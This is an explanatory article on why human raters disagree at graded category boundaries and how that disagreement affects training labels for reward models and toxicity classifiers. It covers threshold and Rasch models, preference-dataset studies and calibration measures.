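# Graded category boundaries and rater disagreement in reward models and content classifiers

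## What is a graded category boundary, and why do raters split at it?

A category has a graded boundary when things belong to it to different degrees, with no sharp point where membership ends. Most everyday categories are like this. People agree that a car is a vehicle and an apartment is not, but people who know what "vehicle" means disagree about a lift or a parachute. "Toxic", "unsafe" and "the better answer" have the same kind of boundary. AI developers use human answers to train software to apply these categories to text and images, so how the software treats borderline cases depends on how people answer them and what developers do with those answers.

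In an invented example, a developer asks ten raters (many papers call them annotators) whether this comment under a news story about a council vote is toxic: "Anyone who voted for this clown deserves the potholes." Six say yes, because it insults both the politician and the voters. Four say no, because this is how people grumble about councils. This 60/40 split makes the comment a borderline case, which is one that competent raters disagree about or that a single rater judges differently on another day.

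The developer now has to turn the ten answers into a training label. Developers usually use the majority answer as a hard label, so this comment is labeled "toxic", the same as a death threat that all ten raters called toxic. A soft label keeps the proportions, here 0.6 toxic and 0.4 not toxic, and the program learns to reproduce them.

A content classifier is a program that learns from many such labels to sort texts or images. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes how one reaches its answer. The last layer of the network produces a score for each class, the scores are converted into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability usually becomes the label. When there are only two classes, somebody has to choose the probability at which "not toxic" turns into "toxic", and that choice depends partly on how serious each kind of mistake is. The inputs at which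 the answer switches form the decision boundary. So a classifier computes graded probabilities even when it outputs only yes or no. Those probabilities need not reflect how the raters split, since a classifier could give the potholes comment a probability of 0.99 and still match the comment's hard label.

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses. It learns from human ratings or from comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score high. The difference between the scores of two responses is called the margin. Raters split on chatbot responses too. Out of ten raters, six may prefer a blunt answer and four a gentle one.

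### How people sort borderline items

Psychologists studied such splits long before anyone trained classifiers on them. In *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), 30 students judged whether the item belonged to the category in each of 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and repeated the task about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The 30 students agreed with each other and repeated their own answers on typical items (chair as furniture) and unrelated ones (cucumber as furniture). On items of middling typicality, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers.

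The parachute example comes from this experiment. *A probabilistic threshold model* (Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, 2010) reports that students classified it as a vehicle in 52% of answers, and that 30% of them changed their answer at the second session. No one changed their mind about the car or the apartment. Across the whole list, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions. A 2006 replication by Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found 19% and 10%.

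Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, explains the pattern with a threshold model. To decide whether a parachute is a vehicle, a person judges how similar it is to their stored idea of a vehicle and says yes if the similarity exceeds a cut-off. Roughly speaking, people share the scale but differ in where they put the cut-off. Each person's answers therefore switch from no to yes at one point, while the share of people who say yes rises gradually with similarity. Égré illustrates this with "tall". If people's cut-offs for calling a man tall follow a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, half of them will call a man of 180 cm tall, and about 84% will call a man of 185 cm tall. The model also explains how a robin can be a better example of a bird than a penguin when both are indisputably birds, since both exceed everyone's cut-off but the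 robin is further above it.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, tested how well similarity predicts membership by plotting the share of yes answers in the 1978 data against typicality. He found the S-shaped curve that the theory requires, along with systematic departures from it. Some departures came from unfamiliar items, and others came from items whose appearance and underlying nature conflicted. For the latter, a misleading appearance tended to raise the typicality rating, while the underlying nature tended to raise the share of yes answers.

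The psychologist Lance Rips had made a stronger version of this point. He asked people to imagine, for example, a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across a set of such cases, people put the object in the category that varies in size (the pizza) in 63% of answers, but judged it more similar to the category with a fixed size (the coin) in 69%. Hampton replies that each category has its own cut-off. Coins hardly vary, so a thing must be very similar to a quarter to count as one, while a pizza can vary more and still count as a pizza. That seems a fair answer to the pizza case, but it does not cover another of Rips's cases, in which chemicals turn a bird-like creature into an insect-like one and people judge it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton grants that different cut-offs cannot explain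 this result and objects to the design of the experiment instead. Toxicity has similar cases. A news report that quotes a slur looks a lot like abuse, but most people would not call it abuse.

### The Rasch model, and three ways to get 60/40

A fixed cut-off yields a fixed answer, so the threshold theory in its plain form has trouble with the students who changed their minds about the parachute. It has to suppose that their cut-offs drifted during the month, and it gives no reason why they should. Verheyen and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing the Rasch model from aptitude testing, where it relates a person's ability to the difficulty of a question. In their version,

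P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − θ)))

where β is the item's position on the similarity scale and θ is the person's cut-off. The right-hand side is the logistic function of β − θ. It is close to 0 when the item lies far below the cut-off, exactly 0.5 when the two coincide, and close to 1 when the item lies far above. (The full model multiplies β − θ by a constant that sets how steep the curve is for each category. The example below sets it to 1.)

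If the potholes comment sits at some point on a scale of toxicity, at least three arrangements of the ten raters' cut-offs would produce six yeses and four noes.

| Where the ten cut-offs lie | Each rater's chance of saying yes | Expected split | Raters expected to change their answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six far below the comment, four far above it | Nearly 1 for six raters, nearly 0 for four | 60/40 | Almost none |
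| All ten at the same point, 0.41 below the comment | 0.60 for everyone | 60/40 | 48% |
| Six at 2.20 below the comment, four at 1.73 above it | 0.90 for six raters, 0.15 for four | 60/40 | 21% |

In all three rows, every rater answers yes or no, so the gradation appears only in the total. The last column assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, so a rater who says yes with probability p each time changes their answer with probability 2p(1 − p).

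For the parachute, the same calculation predicts that about half of the thirty students would change their answer if each had a 52% chance of saying yes, and that none would if each had a settled view. In fact, 30% did. That is only nine people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests a mixture of real uncertainty and stable differences between people. Hampton draws the same conclusion from the 1978 experiment as a whole, since the students contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted each other.

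Verheyen and colleagues tested the model on 250 first-year psychology students in Leuven, who sorted 24 items for each of eight categories, including fish, furniture and sports. The item positions, which the model estimates from the yes and no answers alone, correlated between .94 and .98 with typicality ratings from forty other students. This is good support for reading the scale as similarity. For items in the middle of the typicality range, the model put the chance of a minority answer at 36%, and the students' actual rate was 37%. A rival version that gave everyone the same cut-off wrongly implied that people would contradict themselves as often as they contradicted one another. At the most contested level of typicality in the 1978 data, those rates were 22% and 36% respectively. Students who were strict about one category also tended slightly to be strict about others, with the strongest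 correlation, .34, between furniture and tools.

### Different cut-offs or different criteria

So far everyone ranks the items in the same order and only the cut-offs differ. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, argue that people also differ in the criteria they use. Their example is whether hiking and darts are sports. If everyone takes a sport to be something physically demanding, some people will accept only hiking, some will accept both and some neither, but nobody should accept darts and reject hiking. These people share a criterion but have different cut-offs, so they differ in degree, which Verheyen and Storms call vagueness. If other people care more about rules and competition, darts is the likelier sport for them and the order reverses. Verheyen and Storms call this difference of criteria ambiguity, though they do not mean the ambiguity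 of "bat", which has two unrelated senses.

To separate the two, they fitted a mixture model to the same 250 students' answers. The model sorts people into groups and estimates a separate ordering of the items for each group, while allowing each person their own cut-off. They chose the number of groups for each category using a statistic that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Fruits, vegetables and furniture needed only one group, so differences of degree were enough to explain the disagreement there. Fish, insects, tools and sports needed two, and sciences needed three. The two groups for sports held 51% and 49% of the students, and darts ranked above hiking in one and below it in the other. Further analysis suggested that this was because both groups gave weight to physical exertion, but only one also gave weight to features such as having rules and taking place indoors.

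The single-scale model predicted a share of yes answers for darts between the two groups' actual shares. Yet in the 2010 study, the same kind of model passed its test of fit on the sports data, and its item positions correlated at .98 with typicality. Apparently a single scale can describe a set of ratings quite well even when about half the raters have a somewhat different idea of the category from the rest.

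The two groups still ordered the sports similarly, with a correlation of .91. Verheyen and Storms also concede that their method may impose discrete groups on a continuous spread, in which each person weights the features a little differently, so the number of groups is probably the least secure part of the finding. The reversals are harder to explain away, especially since people rarely reverse the order when items differ on only one dimension. In a study Hampton describes, participants judged pairs of colours between blue and purple and broke the expected order 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials.

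One person can also switch criteria. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019), Verheyen, White and Égré had sixty students sort 132 items into six categories twice, a month apart. The mixture model placed 73% of the students in a different group at the second session for at least one category. The researchers had picked categories already known to produce two groups, and they warn that the figure probably overstates how common such switches are.

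Both kinds of difference could lie behind the potholes comment. Perhaps all ten raters look for insults but disagree about how insulting a remark has to be. Or perhaps some react to the word "clown", while others ask whether the target is a public figure who has to put up with ridicule. A developer who tells raters exactly which features count may remove much of the second kind of disagreement, but the first can remain, because raters who agree that insults matter may still disagree about how much insult is enough.

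### What a split can and cannot show

A 60/40 split can arise in several ways, so it doesn't establish that a comment is toxic to degree 0.6. Hampton makes this point with chess. If 60% of a sample call chess a sport, each person may be unsure and lean slightly towards yes, or 60% may firmly believe it and 40% firmly deny it. He thinks a blend of the two is most likely. Mixed criteria can produce the same split, and so can a sharp boundary whose location nobody knows, if each rater guesses it independently.

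Raters can split even when the category isn't blurred. Verheyen and colleagues give the example of a person with a form of red-green colour blindness, who may consistently and without hesitation call a light a different colour than a person with normal vision does. A sample that includes both kinds of viewer will split, although no viewer finds the case unclear. Splits in AI training data have other causes too, such as carelessness and badly written instructions. We can't distinguish these causes from the proportion of raters who chose each answer. Asking the same people again helps, because a difference in background can't explain why someone disagrees with their own earlier answer. Looking at many items per person also helps, because if two people rank the items in different orders, they are using different criteria.

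The share of yes answers can still be defended as a rough guide to degree of membership. Hampton suggests that when people judge how well a word fits, they are partly estimating how many other speakers would use it that way. If so, the share of raters who say "toxic" is close to what they are trying to judge. People also seem to notice blurred boundaries. In another of Hampton's studies, participants could mark an item as "intermediate" and choose a reason. Their reasons divided evenly among ignorance, an ambiguous term, and uncertainty over whether the category was meant broadly or narrowly. Ignorance came up mostly for biological categories such as birds and fruit.

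Philosophers have argued for much longer about what underlies graded boundaries. They start from the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a version about childhood: a one-day-old human being is a child, and one more day never turns a child into a non-child, so a person who is 36,500 days old, or about a hundred years, is a child. Some part of this argument must be wrong, and the main accounts of vagueness disagree about which part. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, counts the first three accounts below among the most popular.

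- Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that childhood does end on an exact day and that we cannot know which.
- Degree theorists hold that "she is a child" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and that the degree falls as she ages.
- Supervaluationists hold that a borderline statement is neither true nor false, because it comes out true on some acceptable ways of drawing the line and false on others.
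- Contextualists hold that the line moves with the conversation, so that no single cut-off belongs to the word itself.

Each of the first three views has a well-known difficulty. Against a single sharp line, Hampton asks how the word "tall" could ever have become attached to one exact height, and whether Scottish and New Zealand English would each have their own. Degree theories replace the single line with infinitely many, one at every decimal value. In standard fuzzy logic, they also make "he is tall and he is not tall" half true of a man of middling height, which sounds wrong. Supervaluationists avoid that result, but they have to say where the unclear region starts and stops, which seems to require two lines instead of one.

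The experiments do not settle this dispute, and a 60/40 split is compatible with every position in it. But the positions suggest different readings of the potholes comment. An epistemicist can take the six toxic votes as fallible evidence that the comment really is toxic, which makes a hard label look like a reasonable best guess. A degree theorist would say that the hard label misstates the case and that the soft label is at least an attempt at the right number.

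### From single items to comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and there the standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Every response has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the margin:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

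A margin of zero corresponds to an even split, 0.41 to a 60/40 split, and 2.20 to a 90/10 split. These margins match the distances in the table above because the Bradley-Terry and Rasch models use the same curve, with the second response's score in Bradley-Terry taking the place of the rater's cut-off in Rasch.

That substitution removes the rater from the formula. Suppose ten raters find two answers almost equally good and lean slightly towards A. Ten others look at a different pair, and six firmly want the short answer while four firmly want the long one. The Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs a margin of 0.41, provided that training preserves the split.

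## Is rater disagreement error or information?

Whether training should preserve a split between raters depends on whether the minority votes are mistakes. Outvoting the four raters who found the potholes comment harmless removes errors from the data if they were wrong, but discards information if they reacted as a good share of readers would.

### The case for error

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that most research on toxic comments assumes one correct label per comment and takes the majority vote in the hope of finding it. The best argument for majority voting is that it can reduce error without anyone having to identify which raters were wrong. Suppose every comment has a true label and each rater independently picks it 70% of the time. The majority of three raters will then be right 78% of the time, the majority of five 84%, and the majority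 of eleven 92%.

Some raters also know less than others. The survey describes people outside the United States who pose as Americans to get better-paid labeling work and then misread American expressions. It cites an experiment by Waseem in which amateurs labeled more items as hate speech than experts did. Classifiers trained on the experts' labels performed better.

A developer who accepts this picture can go beyond voting and estimate how reliable each rater is. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this by adding one term to the Bradley-Terry model:

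P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(x)(r_A − r_B)))

Here r is the true reward of a response, which is the same for everybody, and σ(x) is the rater's "rationality", which the method estimates from facts about the rater such as age and gender. If σ is 1 for everyone, the formula is plain Bradley-Terry. A rater with a large σ nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, a rater with a σ of 0 picks at random, and a rater with a negative σ picks the response with the lower reward more often. If A's reward is higher by 0.41, a rater with a σ of 3 has a 77% chance of choosing A, and a rater with a σ of −1 has a 40% chance.

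Every rater with a positive σ leans the same way on every pair. If four raters in ten firmly prefer the short answer and would do so again next month, the formula can only fit them with a negative σ, which Liu and colleagues describe as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". A negative σ implies that the same four people will prefer the worse response to every other prompt too. That might be a fair description of someone who keeps choosing wrong answers to sums, but it is an odd one for someone who likes short answers, especially when it is based on their age and gender.

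### The case for information

The other position treats disagreement as information because of what the categories mean. Zhang, Guo and colleagues define toxic comments as those that are "rude, disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". On that definition, people's reactions are part of what makes a comment toxic, so if four in ten readers are not bothered by the potholes comment, that is a fact about the comment. The survey accordingly suggests that there may be no correct label, and that the proportion of raters who say "toxic" may be worth recording instead. The same applies to "the better answer", since an answer is better for somebody. On this view, the arithmetic of voting is still valid, but its first premise, that a true label exists, is false.

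Adding more raters would not show whether disagreement is error or information. A 70/30 split could arise because each rater finds the one true label 70% of the time, or because 70% of readers really do interpret the item differently from the other 30%.

However, Zhang, Guo and colleagues divide dissent into a reducible part, which shrinks as raters get the missing context, more expertise or more time, and an irreducible part, which stays. They don't hold that all dissent is informative, and the two sides can at least test their division.

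### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Datasets for training reward models have often included only a single combined judgment for each pair of responses, so it's impossible to see who dissented. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained and released the individual votes behind two such datasets, both built mainly on requests real users sent to chatbots.

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters judged each pair, and each called it a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. All 189 raters came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies, and the dataset's makers used raters' education to decide who qualified for which tasks.

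HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs of responses, each rated by three to five people. The raters came from a pool of roughly 1,000 crowd workers in the United States, recruited through the data-labeling company Scale AI. They scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness rather than choosing between the two. Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from these scores, treating a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the samples with the most disagreement, which the original public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

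A pair of responses counted as having diverging preferences when raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Under a stricter definition, where each response had to be rated significantly better by at least one rater, the figures are 11% and 15%. HelpSteer2 therefore has less disagreement overall but more strong disagreement. The difference in rating method may be part of the reason, because raters who score responses separately can produce a tie without meaning to.

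These rates alone do not refute the view that dissent is noise. If all four MultiPref raters shared the same preference but each independently picked the wrong response 10% of the time, they would still fail to be unanimous on 34% of pairs. Such slips are a less plausible explanation for pairs on which two raters express strong and opposite preferences.

### What kappa measures

Researchers usually summarise agreement with a statistic called kappa, because raw agreement can be misleading. Two people who label comments at random will coincide fairly often. Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, corrects for this:

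κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each labeled items at random while keeping their own overall rate of "toxic" answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of comments. If each calls half of the comments toxic, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.6. If each calls only 20% toxic, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa falls to about 0.38.

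When the answers form a scale, a weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so a five-point scale penalises a gap of four points sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Zhang and colleagues report quadratically weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both count as "fair" agreement on the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which many researchers still use.

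Kappa doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. Raters who share one opinion but make many mistakes can have the same kappa as careful raters who are split between two opinions. People often use kappa to measure data quality, which assumes that disagreement is a defect.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why raters diverged, and listed ten causes in four classes.

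| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
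| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Response length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on style and other considerations, while another said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither preference is a mistake. Unclear prompts also divided raters. One user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the chatbot introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it printed the command prompt a real server would show and waited for a command. Raters also split over two versions of a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", where the choice is almost purely a matter of taste.

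The datasets differ on refusals, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers. One is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other starts listing them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, length or an unclear prompt, and that most disagreement reflects raters' preferences rather than their errors. The examples make this plausible, but the percentages don't quite establish it.

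The "errors" in the last row are errors in the responses. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group, and a response suggests the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Raters may disagree because some lack the expertise to notice the mistake, or because they all notice it but differ over how much it matters. The 14% and 24% therefore mix rater error with differences of judgment.

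The list also omits rater mistakes, such as misreading the question or clicking the wrong button. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the response pairs, without asking raters why they chose as they did, and these mistakes leave no trace in the text of the responses. If a tired rater picks the wrong answer, and one answer happens to be longer, a reader looking for a cause will attribute the disagreement to length.

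The causes also overlap, since the percentages for each dataset add up to about 160%. Responses in a pair with a false claim may also differ in length or format, and the table can't show which of these divided the raters.

Three of the researchers checked the list by independently assigning causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. They disagreed a fair amount. Their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58, and Krippendorff's alpha, which they set up to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The paper does not state which hand-labeled sample the percentages come from. If it was the 100 pairs, sampling error alone means the true figure behind the 24% could be anywhere between about 17% and 33%.

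### Safety and toxicity labels

Error may play a larger part in safety labeling, where raters are supposed to apply a written content rule instead of their own taste. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement in this kind of labeling. Raters may misunderstand the task or do it badly, the rule may be ambiguous, or the raters may have different values. The remedies are, respectively, better training, a clearer rule, and a decision about whose values to follow.

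Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often misreport their reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's working rules from the labels. A language model first marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". For each rater, a program looks for a short list of concept combinations that predict the label "unsafe", with "safe" as the default. To check the method, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules differed as expected.

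They then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged a chatbot's responses in the same 350 conversations with users who were trying to provoke it. They compared each rater's rules with rules inferred in the same way from safety experts' labels, and three patterns stood out.

- Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues put this down to a misunderstanding of the task.
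- Some marked it as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The researchers blame the content rule, which does not say whether a deflection is good enough.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and the rule does not cover that case either.

Some differences between groups of raters look more like differences in values than errors. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot praised the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials rated this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education objected, but those with a high school education or less did not.

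The study does not estimate what share of disagreement comes from error, and its method could hardly do so. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows which raters disagree about what, but not why. A rater who marks a polite answer to a hateful user as unsafe may have misread the instructions, or may think that a chatbot should not be polite to such a user, and the inferred rule would be the same either way. Oesterling and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no sharp line between ambiguity and a difference of values, because anyone who clarifies a rule has to choose between its possible readings.

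Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, come closer to a figure because they had the raters review their own disagreements. ToxiREX is a collection of Reddit threads in six languages. Three raters per language read each comment in its thread and said whether it might be toxic. If they found a toxic implication, they answered further questions about it, such as whom it was about and whether it was negative. On whether a comment might be toxic, Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.35 for English and 0.42 on average.

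The review covered 47 English comments. With hindsight and access to one another's answers, the raters corrected their mistakes and sorted the remaining disagreements. They called a disagreement "orthogonal" if the differing answers were all correct, "subjective" if it came from different but defensible readings, and "disjunct" if they could not resolve it in any of these ways. They set aside disagreements that followed from an earlier one. In a comment on the Turkish earthquake, for example, one rater recorded harm to Muslim Turks and another recorded bad behavior by President Erdoğan. The comment mentioned both, so they called the disagreement orthogonal.

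Error alone explained the disagreement in 2% to 21% of all comments, depending on the question. That total includes comments on which everyone had agreed from the start. Error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements about whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative, and about a sixth of those about what kind of claim it made. It accounted for all the disagreements on another question, but there were only four. Subjective differences affected up to 19% of comments, and disjunct differences up to 9%.

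This is some of the better evidence that careful people make a fair number of mistakes and also differ for good reasons. It provides little evidence about the potholes comment, though, because Schouten and colleagues reviewed only comments on which all three raters already agreed about toxicity. The figures therefore describe disagreements about what a toxic comment implies. They didn't measure how much of a 60/40 split over "toxic" is error. The review also relied on raters admitting mistakes in front of colleagues, and some may have been too ready to do so, or too polite to call a colleague's answer wrong.

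### Separating the parts of a split

Both positions leave out something that happens when a rater fills in the form. A person who thinks the potholes comment could reasonably go either way still has to tick "toxic" or "not toxic". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, treat this forced choice as a separate source of variation, alongside rater error and real differences in how people read an item. In their model, each rater has a set of answers that they would accept after careful thought. Error may change the set, and the rater then picks one answer from it. The shares of raters choosing each answer follow from

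O = F(Eθ*)

where θ* gives the share of raters who hold each set on reflection, E gives the probabilities that error turns one set into another, F gives the probabilities of picking each answer from a set, and O is the split that the developer sees.

Suppose 30% of raters would accept only "toxic" for the potholes comment, 20% only "not toxic", and 50% either. One in ten of that last group overlooks the case for "not toxic", so the shares become 35%, 20% and 45%. The form allows only one answer, so the 45% who still accept both must choose: 25% of all raters tick "toxic" and 20% tick "not toxic". The final split is 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". The same split would result if 60% of raters accepted only "toxic", 40% accepted only "not toxic", and nobody made a mistake.

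Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can also calculate θ* from O, but only with facts that single answers do not contain, such as how many of the people who ticked "toxic" would also have accepted "not toxic". A second theorem shows that even if raters never make errors, their single answers determine θ* only when the form has an option for every set of answers a rater might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. This change is easy to make, but it does not address rater errors, for which a developer would still have to ask the same people again.

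Without such an option, researchers have to guess which other answers raters would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues could recover only three answers from Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments rated for toxicity: "very toxic", "toxic", and a merged category of "not toxic" and "hard to say". They could not tell how many raters in the merged category would also have accepted "toxic", so they repeated their analysis with assumed values from 0 to 40%.

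The theorems assume that all raters have the same error rates and habits of choosing, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as a simplification. Their model allows many legitimate readings but only one level of reliability, whereas Liu and colleagues' formula lets reliability vary between raters but allows only one true ranking. Real raters presumably differ in both ways, so Guerdan and colleagues' model will tend to count carelessness as an unusual reading, while Liu and colleagues' will tend to count unusual tastes as carelessness.

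In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues gave human raters a 30% chance of recording a set of answers other than the one they would accept on reflection. These errors mattered less than forced choice for picking a model judge to replace the humans, because they affected only the human ratings that every judge had to match. They mattered a good deal for estimating how much of a chatbot's output was toxic. With only one rating per item, the simulated decision to allow or block an item differed from that of the whole population of raters about 30% of the time.

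A simpler calculation needs only two raters and their yes-or-no answers. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, uses it to separate how many items two raters flag from which items they flag:

P(A ≠ B) = |p_A − p_B| + 2 × min{P(only A flags), P(only B flags)}

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of items that raters A and B flag. Suppose A flags 50 of 100 comments and B flags 30, including 28 that A also flagged. They disagree on 24 comments, 22 that only A flagged and two that only B flagged. Because A flagged 20 more comments than B, they had to disagree on at least 20. The other four are the two comments that only B flagged and two that only A flagged, which offset them in the totals.

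Lin combined eleven language models with various instructions and scoring methods to make 880 raters. They read 189 interviews and judged whether each person would screen positive for depression. Among the 540 raters that ranked people reasonably well, two drawn at random disagreed about 40% of the people. Differences in how many people the raters flagged accounted for 38 percentage points of this, and differences in which people they flagged accounted for only 2.3. The lenient raters flagged nearly everyone the strict ones did, and others as well.

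Lin warns that the identity separates the "how many" part from the "which" part "without assigning causes", so it does not show that the first comes from different cut-offs and the second from different criteria. For example, when he had model raters flag equal numbers of people, they still disagreed about 18% of them, so they had ranked people differently all along. The gap in their totals had mostly hidden this.

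Disagreement between human raters could mislead in the same way. If one rater flags insults and another flags insults and swearing, their criteria differ, but the whole disagreement counts as "how many" because the second rater flags everything the first does. If two raters share the same criteria and cut-off but each slips at random on a few comments, they will flag roughly equal numbers, so most of their slips will count as "which" and look like a difference of opinion.

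## How is a model's boundary compared with the raters' split?

A developer can check whether a model reproduces a split among raters, whatever caused it. If 60% of raters call the potholes comment toxic, a classifier that reproduces the split should give "toxic" a probability of about 0.6. The usual test of a classifier's probabilities compares them with the majority label, so a classifier that matches the raters exactly scores badly on it.

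### Calibration against the majority label

A classifier is calibrated in the ordinary sense if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among the items whose predicted label has a probability of 0.9, 90% of the predictions should be correct. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group the items into bins by the probability of the predicted label and calculate

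ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the total number of items, acc_b is the share of correct predictions in the bin, and conf_b is the average probability of the predicted label there. Suppose a classifier labels 100 items with a probability of 0.9 and gets 80 right, and labels another 100 with a probability of 0.6 and gets 60 right. One bin is off by 0.1 and the other by nothing, so the ECE is 0.05.

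Calculating expected calibration error (ECE) requires a correct label for each item, and researchers normally use the majority vote. Suppose raters split 60/40 on every item in a test set. Classifier A always gives the majority label a probability of 0.6, which is the raters' share, while classifier B always gives it 1.0, as if all the raters had agreed. Both classifiers' predictions always match the majority, so both have an accuracy of 1. A's ECE is therefore 0.4, and B's is 0.

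B's certainty is reasonable as a forecast of the majority vote, because a large group that leans 60/40 will nearly always produce the same majority. But a low ECE doesn't establish that a classifier's probabilities show which items people dispute. Adjusting a classifier to lower its ECE can even make its probabilities worse at showing this, since A could only lower its ECE by moving its probabilities towards B's.

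### ChaosNLI and the item-level measures

Baan, Aziz and colleagues made this argument in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) and tested it on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Raters decide whether the second sentence is definitely correct given the first, definitely incorrect, or neither. Nie and colleagues built the dataset in 2020 by collecting 100 new votes on each of 4,645 older pairs for which at most three of five raters had chosen the same label.

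Some of these items split the raters almost evenly. Given "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", 35 raters judged "The woman is sewing" correct, 34 judged it incorrect and 31 chose neither. The raters were unanimous on others. All 100 agreed that if a man running a marathon talks to his friend, then there is a man running, although at least two of the five original raters must have chosen something else.

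The votes reflect the instructions as well as the raters' opinions. Unsure raters were told to pick the best category, so the splits include the forced choices that Guerdan and colleagues warn about. Raters were also told that software would estimate each person's accuracy and that low scorers might be disqualified, which may have led some to guess what others would answer.

Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on one of the older datasets and tested it on the ChaosNLI items from the same source. They compared it with an "oracle" that outputs each label's observed share of the 100 votes. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, and RoBERTa's was 0.14. The oracle always picks the majority label, so its ECE means that the majority label received 75% of the votes on average.

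In place of ECE, they propose three measures that compare the model's probabilities f with the raters' shares π item by item:

- For class frequency, DistCE = ½ Σ |f_c − π_c|, where the sum runs over the labels c. This is the total variation distance. It is 0.4 for classifier B on a 60/40 item and 0 for classifier A.
- For ranking, RankCS is the share of items on which the model puts the labels in the same order as the raters do. It ignores the size of the probabilities, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.
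- For entropy, EntCE = H(f) − H(π), where H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c. Entropy is zero when one label takes everything and highest when all labels are equal. The measure ignores which label is ahead, so a classifier that gives "toxic" 0.4 when 60% of raters chose it has an entropy error of zero.

Baan and colleagues used these measures to examine temperature scaling, a common way to lower ECE. It divides a network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes every probability less extreme. To give the method its best chance, they used a temperature of 2.0, which gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves.

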